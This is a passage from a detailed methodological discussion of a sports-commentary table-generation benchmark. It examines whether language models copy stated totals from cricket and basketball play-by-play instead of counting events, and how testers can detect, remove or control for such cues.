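The format may explain part of this. T20 batters hit more sixes, so zero is a less reliable guess. Fewer batters may be out by the end, which would leave fewer rows with a dismissal line to copy. A model may also remember some of the older scorecards from training, since the one-day innings go back to 2006 while the T20 innings all come from the 2025 season. The experiment was not designed to separate these effects, but it does show that a shorter log is not necessarily easier.

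### How accuracy changes during an innings

To see how length affects accuracy, the researchers gave the models the first five overs of an innings, then the first ten, and so on up to fifty, and recalculated the correct tables for each stage. Gemini's results cover commentary with and without summary lines. The other models' results cover only commentary without them.

With the lines, Gemini's accuracy on batters rose steadily as the innings went on. This would be odd if it were counting, since a longer innings means more to count. But more batters are out by then, and each of them has a dismissal line. If $d$ is the share of batters who are out, overall accuracy is

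$$A = d\,a_{\text{line}} + (1-d)\,a_{\text{no line}}$$

where $a_{\text{line}}$ is the accuracy for batters with a dismissal line and $a_{\text{no line}}$ is the accuracy for those still batting. As long as the first is much higher than the second, overall accuracy can rise with $d$ even while the model gets worse at counting.

Gemini's scores for complete innings fit this account. On commentary without summary lines, Gemini gets 49% of cells right. If eight out of ten batters are out and Gemini does no better than 49% on the other two, it would need about 99% on the eight who are out to reach 89% overall. The same calculation for rows gives about 96%. The eight-in-ten share is only an assumption, but under it Gemini would be using almost every available summary line without error.

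Without the summary lines, the models' accuracy on batters fell as the input grew, though more slowly between overs 20 and 30. Upadhyay and colleagues attribute the slower decline to a quieter phase of play and conclude that models struggle to maintain the state over long contexts.

The curve fits that conclusion, but as the text gets longer, each batter's totals also depend on more deliveries. Those totals are harder to compute after 60 balls than after six, even if the log contains nothing else. Early tables may also be easier because they have few batters and many zeros. To isolate the effect of length, a tester would have to add text without changing the number of deliveries each batter faces.

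For bowlers, the accuracy curves were flatter without the summary lines. With the lines, Gemini's accuracy dipped early and recovered towards the end of the innings. The first version of the paper suggests that the model may have been drawing on memorised phrasing by then, but does not test this.

The researchers also average cell, row and column accuracy and calculate the area under each resulting curve. For batters without the summary lines, the area is 3.25 for Gemini, 1.87 for Llama 70B, 1.59 for Qwen 72B and 1.28 for GPT-4o mini. If the ten stages are one unit apart, the highest possible area is 9, so these areas correspond to average accuracies of roughly 36%, 21%, 18% and 14%.

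The area mainly reflects how accurate a model is overall, although Upadhyay and colleagues treat it as a measure of stability over time. A model that stayed at 15% accuracy throughout would be perfectly stable but have a smaller area than one that dropped from 60% to 20%.

### What happens to the bowlers

For most models, removing the dismissal lines has little effect on accuracy on bowlers. This is expected, because the wicket is the only one of the bowler's figures in a dismissal line.

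In the published paper's results, masking the batters' lines clearly lowers bowler accuracy only for Gemini, from 55% to 43%. Llama loses two points, GPT-4.1 loses one and Qwen gains one. The main text nevertheless states that masking the lines "also degrades bowler accuracy", and suggests that they act as shared anchors for both tables. The appendix mentions only Gemini, which fits the results better.

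Removing the summary lines even improves the RMSE for bowlers in two of the models, from 23.27 to 12.23 for Qwen and from 18.14 to 11.95 for Llama. Their cell accuracy and average percentage errors hardly change, so the improvement probably comes from avoiding a few very large mistakes. The models may sometimes put a batter's figures in a bowler's row, but checking this would require the individual tables they produced.

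The fall in Gemini's score is still unexplained. It appears in both versions, and Gemini's RMSE also worsens, from 4.93 to 7.83. Gemini did best of the models on the bowlers' table when the summary lines were present, so it may have been using information in them, such as who took each wicket. The masking may also have removed more than the batter's figures.

### Averages, columns and two similar Llamas

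According to the first version, removing the summary lines lowers cell accuracy by 42% on average and row accuracy by 87%. These are relative falls, calculated over the batters' and bowlers' tables together. For batters alone, cell accuracy falls by 48 percentage points (from 84% to 36%) and row accuracy by 65 (from 72% to 7%). The relative fall in batters' cell accuracy is about 58%, more than the combined 42% because bowlers' cell accuracy barely changes.

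The same passage gives Gemini's row accuracy with summary lines as 49%, but the table shows 80%. The 49% is Gemini's cell accuracy without the lines. The passage also gives Qwen 7B's row accuracy with the lines as 2%, but the table shows 48%. The 2% is its row accuracy without them.

Column accuracy is the least reliable of the measures. The first version reports an average fall of 9%, but calculating it from the table in the same way as the other two averages gives about 21%. Also, for four of the six models, every column score is exactly 0%, 20% or 40%. Each table has five columns, so a single innings could produce such a score, but an average over hundreds of innings almost certainly would not.

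Without the summary lines, Gemini's listed accuracy on batting columns is 0%, which would mean that it almost never got a whole column right. Yet it got 91% of the entries for sixes right. An innings has at most eleven batters, so that averages less than one wrong entry per innings, and the sixes column should be perfect fairly often. The listed scores may be medians or come from a faulty calculation. In either case, they only weakly support the paper's claim that removing the lines affects columns least.

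The two Llama models also have suspiciously similar results. The 70B model is almost nine times as large as the 8B model, but their cell scores are identical in all four comparisons, while the two Qwen models' cell scores differ by 10 to 17 points. The Llama models' row scores for batters are also identical, and the areas under their length curves differ by only 0.02 for batters and 0.01 for bowlers. The researchers may have scored one Llama model's replies under both names, although the column scores differ. The published version omits the 8B model. Until someone reruns the test, the first version's Llama results are best counted as evidence from one model.

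The main finding holds despite these problems. Accuracy on batters falls sharply for every model in both versions, including GPT-4.1, which was not included in the first comparison.

### GPT-4.1's two scores without the lines

In the published comparison of commentary with and without summary lines, GPT-4.1 gets 61% of the batters' cells right without them. It gets 53% right in the paper's main results, which also use commentary without summary lines and the same kind of prompt.

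The two scores very probably come from different samples. For the main experiments, Upadhyay and colleagues report failure counts out of 1,362, the number of one-day samples including shortened innings. Inputs in those experiments averaged 7,136 tokens, well below the roughly 9,000 for a complete innings. Upadhyay and colleagues do not say which innings the 61% covers. If it covers only complete innings, the other models' scores should also differ between the two tables. Gemini's do, at 49% and 52%, but Llama's and Qwen's are the same in both.

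Accuracy without the summary lines falls as an innings gets longer, so a set that includes shortened innings should be easier. Gemini does score slightly higher on that set, but GPT-4.1 scores eight points lower, so different samples do not fully explain the gap.

The reason may be that GPT-4.1 has memorized some of the scorecards. When the researchers gave it only names, tournament, venue and date, it got 58% of the batters' cells right on older matches, against 17% on matches from 2025. Gemini got 42% and 17%, and the other two models showed much smaller differences. A memorized scorecard helps with a complete innings, but it is often wrong for one that stops after 120 balls, because it gives each player's final figures.

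The results with commentary suggest the same conclusion. GPT-4.1's accuracy on batters drops from 52% on older matches to 40% on matches from 2025, while no other model's accuracy changes by more than three points.

This explanation is a guess. Scoring GPT-4.1 separately on complete and shortened innings could test it. If it is right, the 61% includes some figures that the model neither copied from the commentary nor counted, and removing the summary lines would lower GPT-4.1's score by more than 28 points on matches it had never seen.

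## How summary lines are found and removed

A tester can look for summary lines by reading the log, by examining the pattern of a model's right and wrong answers, or by editing the log and rerunning the model. Reading the log is easiest but only shows that the model could have copied a summary line, while editing it gives the strongest evidence that the model did.

### Reading the log after a high score

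Upadhyay and colleagues read the commentary because GPT-4.1 had scored 89% on the batters' cells, and they noticed lines such as "run out (Chakabva) 5 (9b 0x4 0x6)".

It is easier to tell that a score is too high when the same log can be used for another task of similar difficulty. GPT-4.1 got only 52% of the bowlers' cells right from the same commentary. Nearly every delivery adds to one batter's figures and one bowler's, so a model that counts deliveries should not do so much better on one table than on the other. The prompt and the answer key are inconsistent about byes, which explains some of the gap, but this affects only the bowlers' runs and maidens.

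A program can do part of the reading by searching for a line that contains a batter's name and his correct runs and balls from the answer key. The search needs both numbers because a 1 or a 4 appears throughout the commentary. In the example over, a search for Khan, 7 and 5 finds only his dismissal line. The program must also account for the notation. In the run-out example, the name in brackets is the fielder's, but the 5 runs belong to the batter.

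Such a search misses totals written as words, as when a commentator says that a batter has reached his fifty.

### Patterns in the answers

A model that copies summary lines tends to get complete rows right. In the first version of the cricket experiments, Gemini 2.5 Flash got 89% of cells and 80% of the batters' complete rows right with the summary lines in place. If its errors had fallen at random across the five columns, it would have got only about 56% of rows right ($0.89^5$).

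That gap is weaker evidence than it looks, because a gap remains without the lines, when the same calculation predicts 3% of rows and Gemini got 17%. Short innings are easy to count, so they also produce complete rows.

Sorting the batters by balls faced deals with this problem. A model that counts deliveries with a 3% error rate on each would get the total right for about 86% of batters who faced 5 balls, but for only 6% of those who faced 90. A model that copies the total from the dismissal line should do about equally well on both groups, since the line is no harder to read after a long innings.

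The tester can also cut each log at several points and score the model on each piece. Accuracy that rises with length, as Gemini's did, suggests copying, but a model that had memorized the final scorecard would produce a similar curve. The tester can rule out memorization by using matches that were invented or played after the model's training.

A flat accuracy curve does not rule out summary lines in the log. If the feed printed both current batters' figures after every over, a model could copy them from the start, and its accuracy would not be expected to rise.

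A more direct comparison is between batters in the same innings with and without a summary line. It requires only the log and the model's saved answers. A one-day innings normally ends with two batters not out, or one if the whole team is dismissed, so the 498 innings in SporTabSet should contain between 500 and 1,000 batters without a summary line. Upadhyay and colleagues' tables average over both groups.

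Batters who finish not out are an unusual group, though. Some came in for the last three balls and others batted through most of the innings, so the tester should compare dismissed and not-out batters who faced a similar number of balls. If, among batters who faced about 30 balls, a model got 95% of rows right for those dismissed and 15% for those not out, the gap would be hard to explain by anything other than the missing summary lines.

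### A program that only copies

A cue-only baseline is the score of a program that copies summary lines and ignores all events. For the batters' table, the program needs three steps:

1. List every batter named in the log.
2. If a batter has a dismissal line, copy his runs, balls, fours and sixes, and calculate his strike rate.
3. If he has none, write zeros.

The rules of cricket largely determine this program's row accuracy. Two batters are in at any time, so a team that has lost $w$ wickets has normally used $w+2$ batters, $w$ of whom have a dismissal line. A team that loses all ten wickets has used eleven batters, ten of whom have a dismissal line.

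| Wickets lost | Batters used | Share with a dismissal line |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 60% |
| 5 | 7 | 71% |
| 6 | 8 | 75% |
| 7 | 9 | 78% |
| 8 | 10 | 80% |
| 9 | 11 | 82% |
| 10 | 11 | 91% |

If a typical full one-day innings ends with six to nine wickets down, the program would get roughly 75% to 82% of rows right. This estimate comes from the rules and that assumption, not from running the program on the 498 innings. Teams that win a run chase with wickets to spare would lower the true figure, and teams that are bowled out would raise it. Including innings cut off after 120 balls would also lower it, because few batters are out by then.

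In the first version of the experiments, the four larger or stronger models got 74% to 80% of rows right with the summary lines in place, about what a program would get without reading any deliveries.

Qwen 2.5 7B scored only 48%. It probably made many copying errors, such as leaving figures out of its lists. So a model can score well below the baseline on a log full of summary lines without counting anything.

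The same estimate works for single cells. In an innings with seven wickets down, the batters' table has 45 cells, and the program copies 35 of them correctly. If writing zeros for the two batters still in gets one cell in five right, usually the sixes, the program has 37 cells right, or 82%. That one-in-five rate is close to the 16% to 22% that models got on 2025 matches without commentary. GPT-4.1's 89% is 40 cells, so on this estimate it gets about three more cells right per innings than the program.

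The baseline shows only how much of the score a model can get without counting. Matching it does not prove that a model copied, because a model that counted every delivery and made mistakes on a fifth of the batters would get the same row score.

A check for shortcuts can miss one. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber made this point in 2019 about partial-input baselines, models that see only part of each test question. If such a model scores well, the test has a shortcut, but if it scores badly, the test may still have one that depends on combining the parts.

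In the worked over, Silva has no dismissal line, so a program that copies those lines gives him zeros. But if the log also gives the team's score as 9-1, a model can subtract Khan's 7 and the one wide from 9 to get Silva's single run. A baseline that reads only dismissal lines or only team scores will not find this shortcut.

### Changing a total to disagree with the events

A conflict test shows more directly what a model uses. The tester changes Khan's score in his dismissal line to 17, leaves the deliveries alone and asks for the scorecard again. An answer of 17 suggests that the model used the line, while 7 suggests that it used the deliveries.

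The figures in the edited line have to be consistent with each other. "Khan c Cole b Reed 17 (5b 1x4 0x6)" contradicts itself, because with one four and no sixes the other four balls would have to produce 13 runs without reaching the boundary, and a model might not rely on the line for that reason. "17 (5b 2x4 1x6) SR: 340.00" is at least possible. If an end-of-over block gives the team's score or Reed's figures, the tester has to change those as well.

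The false number should also be one that the model is unlikely to reach by miscounting. If the line said 8, an answer of 8 could come from copying or from adding one run too many.

Running the model a third time with the line deleted helps to explain why it copied.

| Answer with the false line | Answer with no line | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | 7 | The model can count these deliveries but copies when it can |
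| 17 | A wrong number | The model copies and cannot count them reliably |
| 7 | 7 | The model counts whether or not there is a line |
| 7 | A wrong number | Luck, or the line helped in some way other than copying |

One batter is not enough to establish any of these explanations. The tester needs to measure how often answers follow the summary line across many edited rows, preferably grouped by how many balls the batter faced.

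A reader who sees 17 in the official line and 7 in the deliveries might reasonably suspect that the log is missing a few balls. So an answer of 17 is a mistake only if the prompt says that the totals may be wrong and the deliveries take priority. Without that instruction, the test measures which source the model relies on, and the tester should report the result that way.

In *SportsMetrics*, Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) used basketball to test a different conflict, between the instructions and what a model already knows about the sport, with no stated total. Models read the play-by-play of NBA games and gave each team's points under a new rule that every successful shot was worth one point instead of one, two or three.

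The size of a model's error gives some idea of which rule it followed. A team with 28 two-point baskets, 12 three-pointers and 18 free throws has 110 points under the normal rules and 58 under the new one, so a model that ignored the change would be off by 52 points. Six of the seven models were off by 14 to 27 points on average, which suggests that they followed the new rule at least some of the time. The averages don't show more than that, because a model that was exactly right in half the games and ignored the rule in the other half would also be off by about 26 points. Counting how many answers match each rule would be more informative.

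In another test, Hu and colleagues swapped the teams of two players from each side in the list of players. This edit is harder to interpret because the swapped players may have scored similar numbers of points. Ignoring the swap would then barely change the team totals, and the long-context models were already off by 9 to 25 points on unedited games. An edit has to be large compared with a model's ordinary mistakes, which is another reason to choose 17 over 8.

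Hu and colleagues also replaced players' names with the names of science-fiction characters. All the models did worse, and they suggest that the models had been guessing scores from familiar names. But they also report leaving the play-by-play text unchanged. If the new names appeared only in the list of players, a model could no longer match a renamed player's baskets to a team, and would make mistakes even if it followed every event.

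### Removing the lines by rule

Once a tester has found the lines, a program can delete them by matching their format. Suppose that the worked over ends like this in the raw feed:

```
0.6
W
Reed to Khan, OUT
Khan c Cole b Reed 7 (5b 1x4 0x6) SR: 140.00
end of over 1   9 runs   CRR: 9.00
Silva 1* (1b)   Reed 1-0-9-1
```

Upadhyay and colleagues describe their masking in words, and the patterns they print belong to the parser that builds the answer key. Those patterns are still a useful starting point. The parser stops at the first "CRR:", "end of over" or " SR: " it meets. Here that would be " SR: ", so it would drop the strike rate and the whole end-of-over block.

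The parser keeps Khan's other figures, which are in the part of the line it later searches to find how he got out. A tester who wants to remove those figures needs another rule.

| Rule | What is left of the line | What a model can still copy |
|---|---|---|
| Cut at " SR: " | Khan c Cole b Reed 7 (5b 1x4 0x6) | Runs, balls, fours and sixes |
| Delete only the figures | Khan c Cole b Reed | How Khan got out |
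| Delete the whole line | Nothing | Nothing |

To delete only the figures, the program can search for the following pattern, in which `\d+` stands for any whole number:

```
\d+ \(\d+b \d+x4 \d+x6\)
```

The pattern matches "7 (5b 1x4 0x6)" and the "5 (9b 0x4 0x6)" in the run-out example. It does not match CricketArchive's "25 (15 balls, 5x4, 0x6)", which gives the same information in a different format, so each feed needs its own rules. It also does not match a sentence saying that a batter was bowled for 45. After editing the log, the tester can run the copying program on it to check that the program no longer finds any figures.

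A removal is clean if it meets three conditions:

- A careful reader can still work out every answer from what is left.
- The correct answers stay the same.
- No partial totals remain.

### Lost evidence about wickets

Deleting the whole dismissal line leaves "Reed to Khan, OUT". Whether Reed gets credit for the wicket depends on how Khan got out, which "OUT" alone doesn't show but the commentator's description of the ball often does.

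Some results from the first version of the cricket experiments fit this problem. When Upadhyay and colleagues removed the summary lines, Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy on bowlers' wickets fell 17 points, from 83% to 66%. Its overall accuracy on bowlers fell 4 points, from 41% to 37%. Wickets are one of five columns, so they account for 3.4 of those 4 points.

The same explanation does not work for Gemini. Its wicket accuracy, worked out from its other scores, fell by only about 6 points, which would account for roughly 1 of the 10 points it lost on bowlers.

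Llama may have lost information it needed. If a model credits every "OUT" to the bowler, one run out in an innings with six bowlers makes one of the six wicket cells wrong, or 17%. But many innings have no run out, so this mistake alone would probably cause a smaller fall.

The cricket scorecard entry "c Cole b Reed" repeats in a fixed format that Reed took a wicket, so a model can count Reed's wickets by searching for "b Reed" without reading any deliveries. If the descriptions of the balls still show how each batter got out, removing these entries leaves the answer in the text but makes it harder to find.

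The wording in Upadhyay and colleagues' paper suggests that they removed the whole phrase describing a dismissal, not just the figures. They write that they masked "all dismissal-related summaries", and their example of a summary starts with "run out (Chakabva)", before the figures. The masked text of one dismissal would go a long way towards settling the question, but the five-over sample they print contains no dismissals.

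A tester could separate the two explanations by writing "OUT, caught" or "OUT, run out" in the event itself, which restores the missing evidence without the extra line. If wicket accuracy recovered, the original masking had probably removed information the model needed.

Missing information about who took the wicket hardly affects the batters' figures. Khan's runs and balls depend on the five deliveries to him, and all five are still in the log. The missing information therefore cannot explain the large fall in accuracy on batters.

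### Changes to the answer key

The answer key can change if the tester builds it after removing the lines. The parser in SporTabSet gives a bowler a wicket only if the ball has a "W" and the text after it contains one of a few terms, such as " c ", " b " or " lbw ". Without Khan's dismissal line, the parser would find the "W" but none of the terms, so it would give Reed no wickets, and a model that correctly gave him one would be marked wrong.

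Upadhyay and colleagues seem to have avoided this. Their key matches the official scorecards too closely to be missing the bowlers' wickets, so they must have built it from the unmasked text.

A rule that deletes too much causes a related problem. Suppose a tester deletes every line containing Khan's name and a number. This removes the dismissal line, but also "Reed to Khan, 1 run" and "Reed to Khan, 2 runs". Khan's runs in the remaining lines add up to 4. If the answer key is still 7, no model can reach it by counting. If the tester recomputes the key from the edited log, it becomes 4, and the test has changed without anybody noticing.

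To check whether a removal rule deletes too much, the tester builds the answer key from the raw log and again from the edited log, then compares the two. Any difference means that the rule removed something the parser needed. A model may still be able to find the answer from wording the parser cannot interpret, such as "skied to cover and caught", so the tester has to read the cases where the two keys differ.

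### Partial totals that survive

Commentators keep count as they describe play, and rules written for summary lines miss most of these counts. In the five-over sample, the commentary on Tamim's second four includes the phrase "gets the second boundary of the over". The phrase counts boundaries in only one over, but Tamim hit no others in the five overs, so a model that copied the 2 would give his correct total of fours.

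Milestones are a bigger problem for long innings. If a commentator says a batter has reached his fifty and the batter finishes with 63, a model has to count only the runs after that point. Mentions of a bowler's third wicket or a maiden over similarly reveal part of the bowlers' table.

Simple rules do not work well on these phrases. A program that deleted every ordinal number from the sample would delete three, and only the one in the second boundary is part of a running count. The other two are in "fifth stump", which describes where the ball went, and "Third man", a fielding position, so deleting them would damage the description without removing any totals. A tester could instead have another language model mark the phrases that state a running count, and then check some of them by hand.

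Partial totals make the edited test easier than it should be, so the scores without summary lines may still partly reflect copying. A model's accuracy from counting alone could be lower than the 34% to 61% that Upadhyay and colleagues report for batters.

### Side effects of a new layout

Removing lines can also change the layout of the text, and layout affects accuracy. In *Input Matters*, Sundararajan, Sripada and Reiter (2025) had two models summarize NBA play-by-play data in three formats, and marked 3,312 factual errors by hand in 180 summaries. Compared with unstructured text, putting the data in JSON reduced the error rate by 69% for Llama 3.1 70B and by 65% for Qwen 2.5 72B. Arranging it in rows reduced the rate by 54% and 51%, respectively.

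The task was to write a summary, not fill in a table, so the numbers may not carry over to scorecards. But Qwen 2.5 72B is also one of the models in the cricket experiments, and the effect is large enough to worry about. If a masking program joined lines or removed the breaks between overs, some of the drop in accuracy could come from the change in layout.

Replacing the figures with a neutral marker of similar length keeps the layout almost unchanged. As a control, the tester can also delete an equal amount of text without totals, such as remarks about the weather. If accuracy stays the same in the control, the change in layout probably didn't cause any drop in accuracy seen after removing the totals.

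### Tests built without stated totals

Some designers keep the totals out from the beginning, which is easiest when the source stores them separately from the descriptions. ESPN's basketball data has the teams' scores in their own columns. In *SportsMetrics*, Hu and colleagues withheld those columns and the labels that mark which plays scored. They did not have to edit any sentences, so there was little risk of deleting evidence.

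Their results come from an earlier generation of models. GPT-3.5 Turbo had the lowest average error, about 9 points on team totals that usually lie between 100 and 120, and the worst model was off by 94. Even with the totals removed, the score reflects more than counting. GPT-4's average error was 25 points, and 79% of its replies contained zeros or empty values, so some of its trouble was with filling in the form.

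The basketball half of SporTabSet also starts from ESPN's pages. Upadhyay and colleagues collect each event with its time and the current score, then delete scores in brackets and phrases such as "LAL 102-98". A team's running score would help a model even though it doesn't give any player's total. If the score goes up by three after a basket, the model does not need to work out from the description that the shot was a three-pointer.

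Here the answer key comes from the official box score, so deleting text cannot change it, but the key may include statistics that the text does not contain. An earlier draft of the paper said that a program cannot reconstruct every statistic from the commentary. The later version says that the information is there but simple rules cannot extract it, and that a hand check of a tenth of the games found complete agreement. Hu and colleagues left turnovers (plays in which a team loses the ball) out of their own test because ESPN's descriptions may not mention all of them. SporTabSet includes a turnovers column, so unless ESPN's coverage has improved, models may lose marks for turnovers missing from the text.

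Testers can avoid depending on a website by generating the whole game. *When Reasoning Meets Information Aggregation* (Hu, Song and colleagues, 2024) introduced SportsGen, a program that writes basketball games one possession at a time. For each possession, it sets the number of actions and uses the team's scoring record to determine whether the possession ends in a basket. It then selects a sequence of actions that fits, such as a rebound followed by a missed shot, and uses a template to turn each action into a sentence. The program records the points as it goes, so the tester knows the correct score without parsing anything.

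SportsGen also lets the tester set the share of actions that are scoring plays, from one in three to one in six. In real commentary, the tester can change this share only by adding or deleting events.

Synthetic text can still fail to contain the answer. The templates for a successful shot include "executes a tip shot" and "executes a 21-foot step back jumpshot", neither of which makes clear that the ball went in. A reader can only guess that it did, based on how explicit the templates for missed shots are. This may be one reason Gemini 1.5 Pro did much worse on the generated games. When it read ten plays at a time, it got 64% of the teams' quarter scores exactly right on real games and 15% on generated ones. The two sets also differ in other ways, including how often teams score. Given a whole quarter at once, it got fewer than 5% right on either set, though that 2024 result is weak evidence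 about current models.

LiveSum, another test from 2024, requires models to count events in football commentary. Upadhyay and colleagues point out that each event changes only one value in its table, whereas a single ball in cricket can change five or more. Live football commentary often repeats the score after a goal but less often gives running counts of fouls or corners, so a tester should check the goals column for copying.

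SportsGen could be used to measure how much totals help a model, because the program tracks the score after every play. A tester could print the same game with a correct total, a false total and no total, and be sure that all three versions describe the same events. This effect can't be measured from a log that never had totals.

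## What the fall in accuracy shows about reasoning

Without the summary lines, the four models in the published comparison lose 28 to 46 points on the batters' table. It is easy to conclude that the models had been copying and that they cannot keep track of an innings. These are separate conclusions, and the evidence for the copying is much stronger. Written out in full, the argument has three premises and two conclusions:

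1. Once the lines are gone, the remaining events still determine every right answer.
2. Nothing else that matters has changed.
3. Accuracy falls sharply.
4. So most of the earlier score came from extraction.
5. So the model does not track state.

The premises hold up well for batters, because the masking leaves the deliveries in place and the lost information about wickets affects only bowlers. The best evidence that the masked commentary still contains the answers comes from a version of the task in which Upadhyay and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash list the events and a program add them up. Gemini got 94% of the batters' cells right this way, compared with 86% with the ordinary prompt when the summary lines were available to copy.

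The conclusion about extraction depends on how far accuracy falls when the summary lines are removed, while the conclusion about tracking depends on how low accuracy is without them. A model that scored 30% both with and without the lines would show no fall, but there would be just as much reason to doubt that it can count. Three of the four models come close to this on the bowlers' table, where they lose two points or less but still get only 38% to 51% of the cells right.

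An awkward prompt or a long input would lower both scores, so it would barely weaken the claim that the models were copying, but it could undermine the claim that they cannot track state.

### How much of the score came from copying

The fall in accuracy includes only the answers a model could not get without the summary lines, so it misses any that the model copied but could also have got without them. GPT-4.1 lost 31% of its correct cells, Gemini 43%, Llama 3.3 70B 54% and Qwen 2.5 72B 58%, so only Llama and Qwen lost more than half.

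The true share of copied cells is probably higher than this comparison shows. A model can copy the zero in "0x6" from a dismissal line, then write the same zero by default when the line is gone. The cell is right both times, so it isn't counted as copied. Complete rows are harder to get right by default, and Gemini lost 79% of those in the first version of the experiments. Its accuracy when the lines were present also rose as more batters got out, which is hard to explain unless it was using the lines.

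It is therefore reasonable to conclude that most of the score came from extraction, but the exact share is unknown. A conflict test on the same innings could measure it.

### Answers still depend on the events

Two of the experiments that Upadhyay and colleagues ran on matches from 2025 together rule out the strongest form of the claim that "the model does not track state", which is that the events make no difference to its answers. The models saw no commentary in the memory test described earlier and saw the masked commentary in the other experiment.

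| Model | Cells right, no commentary | Cells right, masked commentary | RMSE, no commentary | RMSE, masked commentary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 17% | 60% | 23.3 | 5.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 17% | 40% | 22.7 | 12.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 22% | 36% | 25.9 | 20.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 16% | 32% | 25.7 | 19.8 |

The two experiments may not have used exactly the same innings, but the gap for Gemini is too large for that to matter much. All four models did better with the commentary, even though it contained no dismissal lines and the matches were too recent for them to have learned the scorecards. They must have been getting some information from the deliveries.

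Some models may have made only rough estimates of a batter's runs, for example from how often his name appears. A batter named 80 times has probably made more runs than one named five times. Such estimates could easily explain Llama's and Qwen's modest gains, but not Gemini's, because a rough estimate would rarely give the exact number.

GPT-4.1's totals were also too low more often than too high, as one would expect from a model that reads the deliveries but misses some of them.

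So the second conclusion is defensible if it means only that these models track state unreliably under the test conditions. How much this shows about their ability depends on those conditions.

### Almost no room for working

The prompt includes an instruction to think step by step, which normally gets a model to write out its reasoning before it answers. But the prompt also rules out prose, and the average reply of 359 tokens had room for little besides the two tables. Even without the tables, 359 tokens is little more than one for each of the 300 or so deliveries in a complete innings.

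The task is much harder than it sounds because, when the model reaches Tamim's runs, it has to produce the total without writing down any subtotals first. It has to do all the counting inside the network, in a fixed number of layers. The theory of shallow shortcuts shows that a Transformer can do some computations of this kind, but a particular model may not have learned to do them.

A human scorer who read 300 deliveries and then wrote out the scorecard without having taken notes would also make many mistakes, but those mistakes wouldn't show that he couldn't score a cricket match.

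GPT-4.1, Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5 have no hidden reasoning mode, so their visible replies contain all of their working. But according to Google's developer guide *Gemini thinking*, Gemini 2.5 Flash by default generates hidden reasoning before it replies. The model adjusts the amount of reasoning, up to a budget of 24,576 tokens, and developers can turn it off by setting the budget to zero.

Upadhyay and colleagues list the temperature and one other sampling setting for their models, but no thinking budget. On a sample of 100 innings, Gemini's replies averaged 330 tokens. Google's software counts thinking tokens separately from reply tokens, so this average doesn't show whether Gemini used thousands of thinking tokens to tally events before replying or none at all.

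If Gemini was reasoning privately, its 52% on masked commentary is more damaging, because it could have kept a full tally and either did not or made mistakes in it. If the researchers switched the reasoning off, Gemini worked under the same limits as the other three models. The researchers may still be able to find out which happened, because each response from Google includes the number of thinking tokens used. A rerun on the newer Gemini 3 models would be less ambiguous, because developers cannot switch thinking off completely in them.

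The obvious missing experiment is to keep the commentary masked, let the models write as much as they like, and score only their final tables.

### Splitting the task into smaller pieces

Upadhyay and colleagues did try several ways of making the job easier, all on masked commentary. These are the percentages of batters' cells that three models got right. (The researchers left out Qwen, which was slow and often failed to produce usable output.)

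| Method | What the model still has to do | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4.1 | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One prompt | Count every player's figures over the whole input | 52 | 53 | 39 |
| Two chunks | Count every player's figures in each half | 81 | 48 | 40 |
| Four chunks | The same for each quarter | 83 | 48 | 44 |
| Eight chunks | The same for each eighth | 86 | 52 | 48 |
| One player at a time | Count one player's figures | 89 | 55 | 41 |
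| Event tuples | Read each delivery, with no totals | 94 | 64 | 56 |

In the chunk method, the model fills in a scorecard for each piece of the innings, and a program combines the scorecards. If Tamim made 20 runs in the first half and 13 in the second, the program adds the two totals.

It is not obvious that this should help. If every delivery carries the same error rate $p$, as in the earlier formula, and a batter faces $a$ balls in the first half and $b$ in the second, the chance of getting both halves right is

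$$(1-p)^a \times (1-p)^b = (1-p)^{a+b}$$

which is the same as for the whole innings at once. Cutting the text in two only improves the total if the model also becomes more reliable on each delivery.

GPT-4.1's results roughly fit the formula, since its accuracy stayed within five points of where it started, but Gemini's do not. For Gemini's accuracy to rise from 52% to 81%, its error rate per delivery would have to fall to about a third, since $\ln 0.52 / \ln 0.81 \approx 3.1$. The formula is crude and ignores cells that are right by default, but it shows that Gemini handled the same deliveries far better when given fewer at once. If Gemini was reasoning privately, it may also have done more reasoning in total, because each chunk got its own reasoning budget.

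GPT-4.1 may have failed to improve because it had memorized some of the scorecards. If it returned a batter's final figures for both halves, the program would double them. Its RMSE rose from 9.6 to 12.8 with two chunks, which fits this explanation but does not prove it.

### Following one player at a time

In the player method, one call to the model lists the players and a separate call then fills in each player's row. The program doesn't sum anything, so Gemini's score of 89%, with an RMSE of only 0.7, shows that it could produce a batter's totals by itself. This means it can track state, at least for a single player over one innings.

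Upadhyay and colleagues say that each of these calls contained the full commentary, but their token counts do not match this. The method used 16 calls per innings on average, so sending the full commentary every time would have taken more than 100,000 input tokens. They report about 28,700. That is close to what it would take to send the full commentary once to list the players and then, for each player, only the deliveries that mention him. If that is what happened, the model only had to count each player's deliveries, without having to find them among the others.

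The paper mainly attributes the models' errors to trouble keeping many players' figures apart rather than to trouble with arithmetic. The basketball results support this explanation, because handling one player at a time raised Llama's accuracy from 29% to 62% and GPT-4.1's from 45% to 67%. Gemini's cricket results also support it.

But GPT-4.1 and Llama each gained only two points on cricket batters. They still got about half the cells wrong with one player to follow, and perhaps only his deliveries to read, so keeping players apart cannot be the main difficulty there. Their totals did get closer to the correct ones (Llama's RMSE fell from 18.2 to 10.0).

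The replies were again too short to include any working, at about 1,100 tokens across 16 calls, or 70 tokens per call. GPT-4.1 was still trying to add up dozens of deliveries without writing out the steps.

### Listing events for a program to add

The last method asks the model for tuples, short records that each state one change to one figure. For "Reed to Khan, FOUR" in the worked over, the model would write:

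```
(Khan, Runs, 4)
(Khan, Fours, 1)
(Khan, Balls_Faced, 1)
(Reed, Runs_Given, 4)
(Reed, Balls, 1)
```

A program then groups the tuples by player and adds them up. The model reads each event $e_t$ and works out what it changes, while the program stores the state $s_t$, so the model never needs Khan's score.

Gemini's 94% therefore shows that it reads individual deliveries very well. It knows who faced the ball, how many runs to credit and that a wide does not count as a ball faced. The score is no evidence that Gemini can add up 300 deliveries, because it never had to. (Upadhyay and colleagues describe the adding as the work of a rule-based program, although their appendix words that step like a prompt. If a model did the adding after all, the 94% would be more impressive.)

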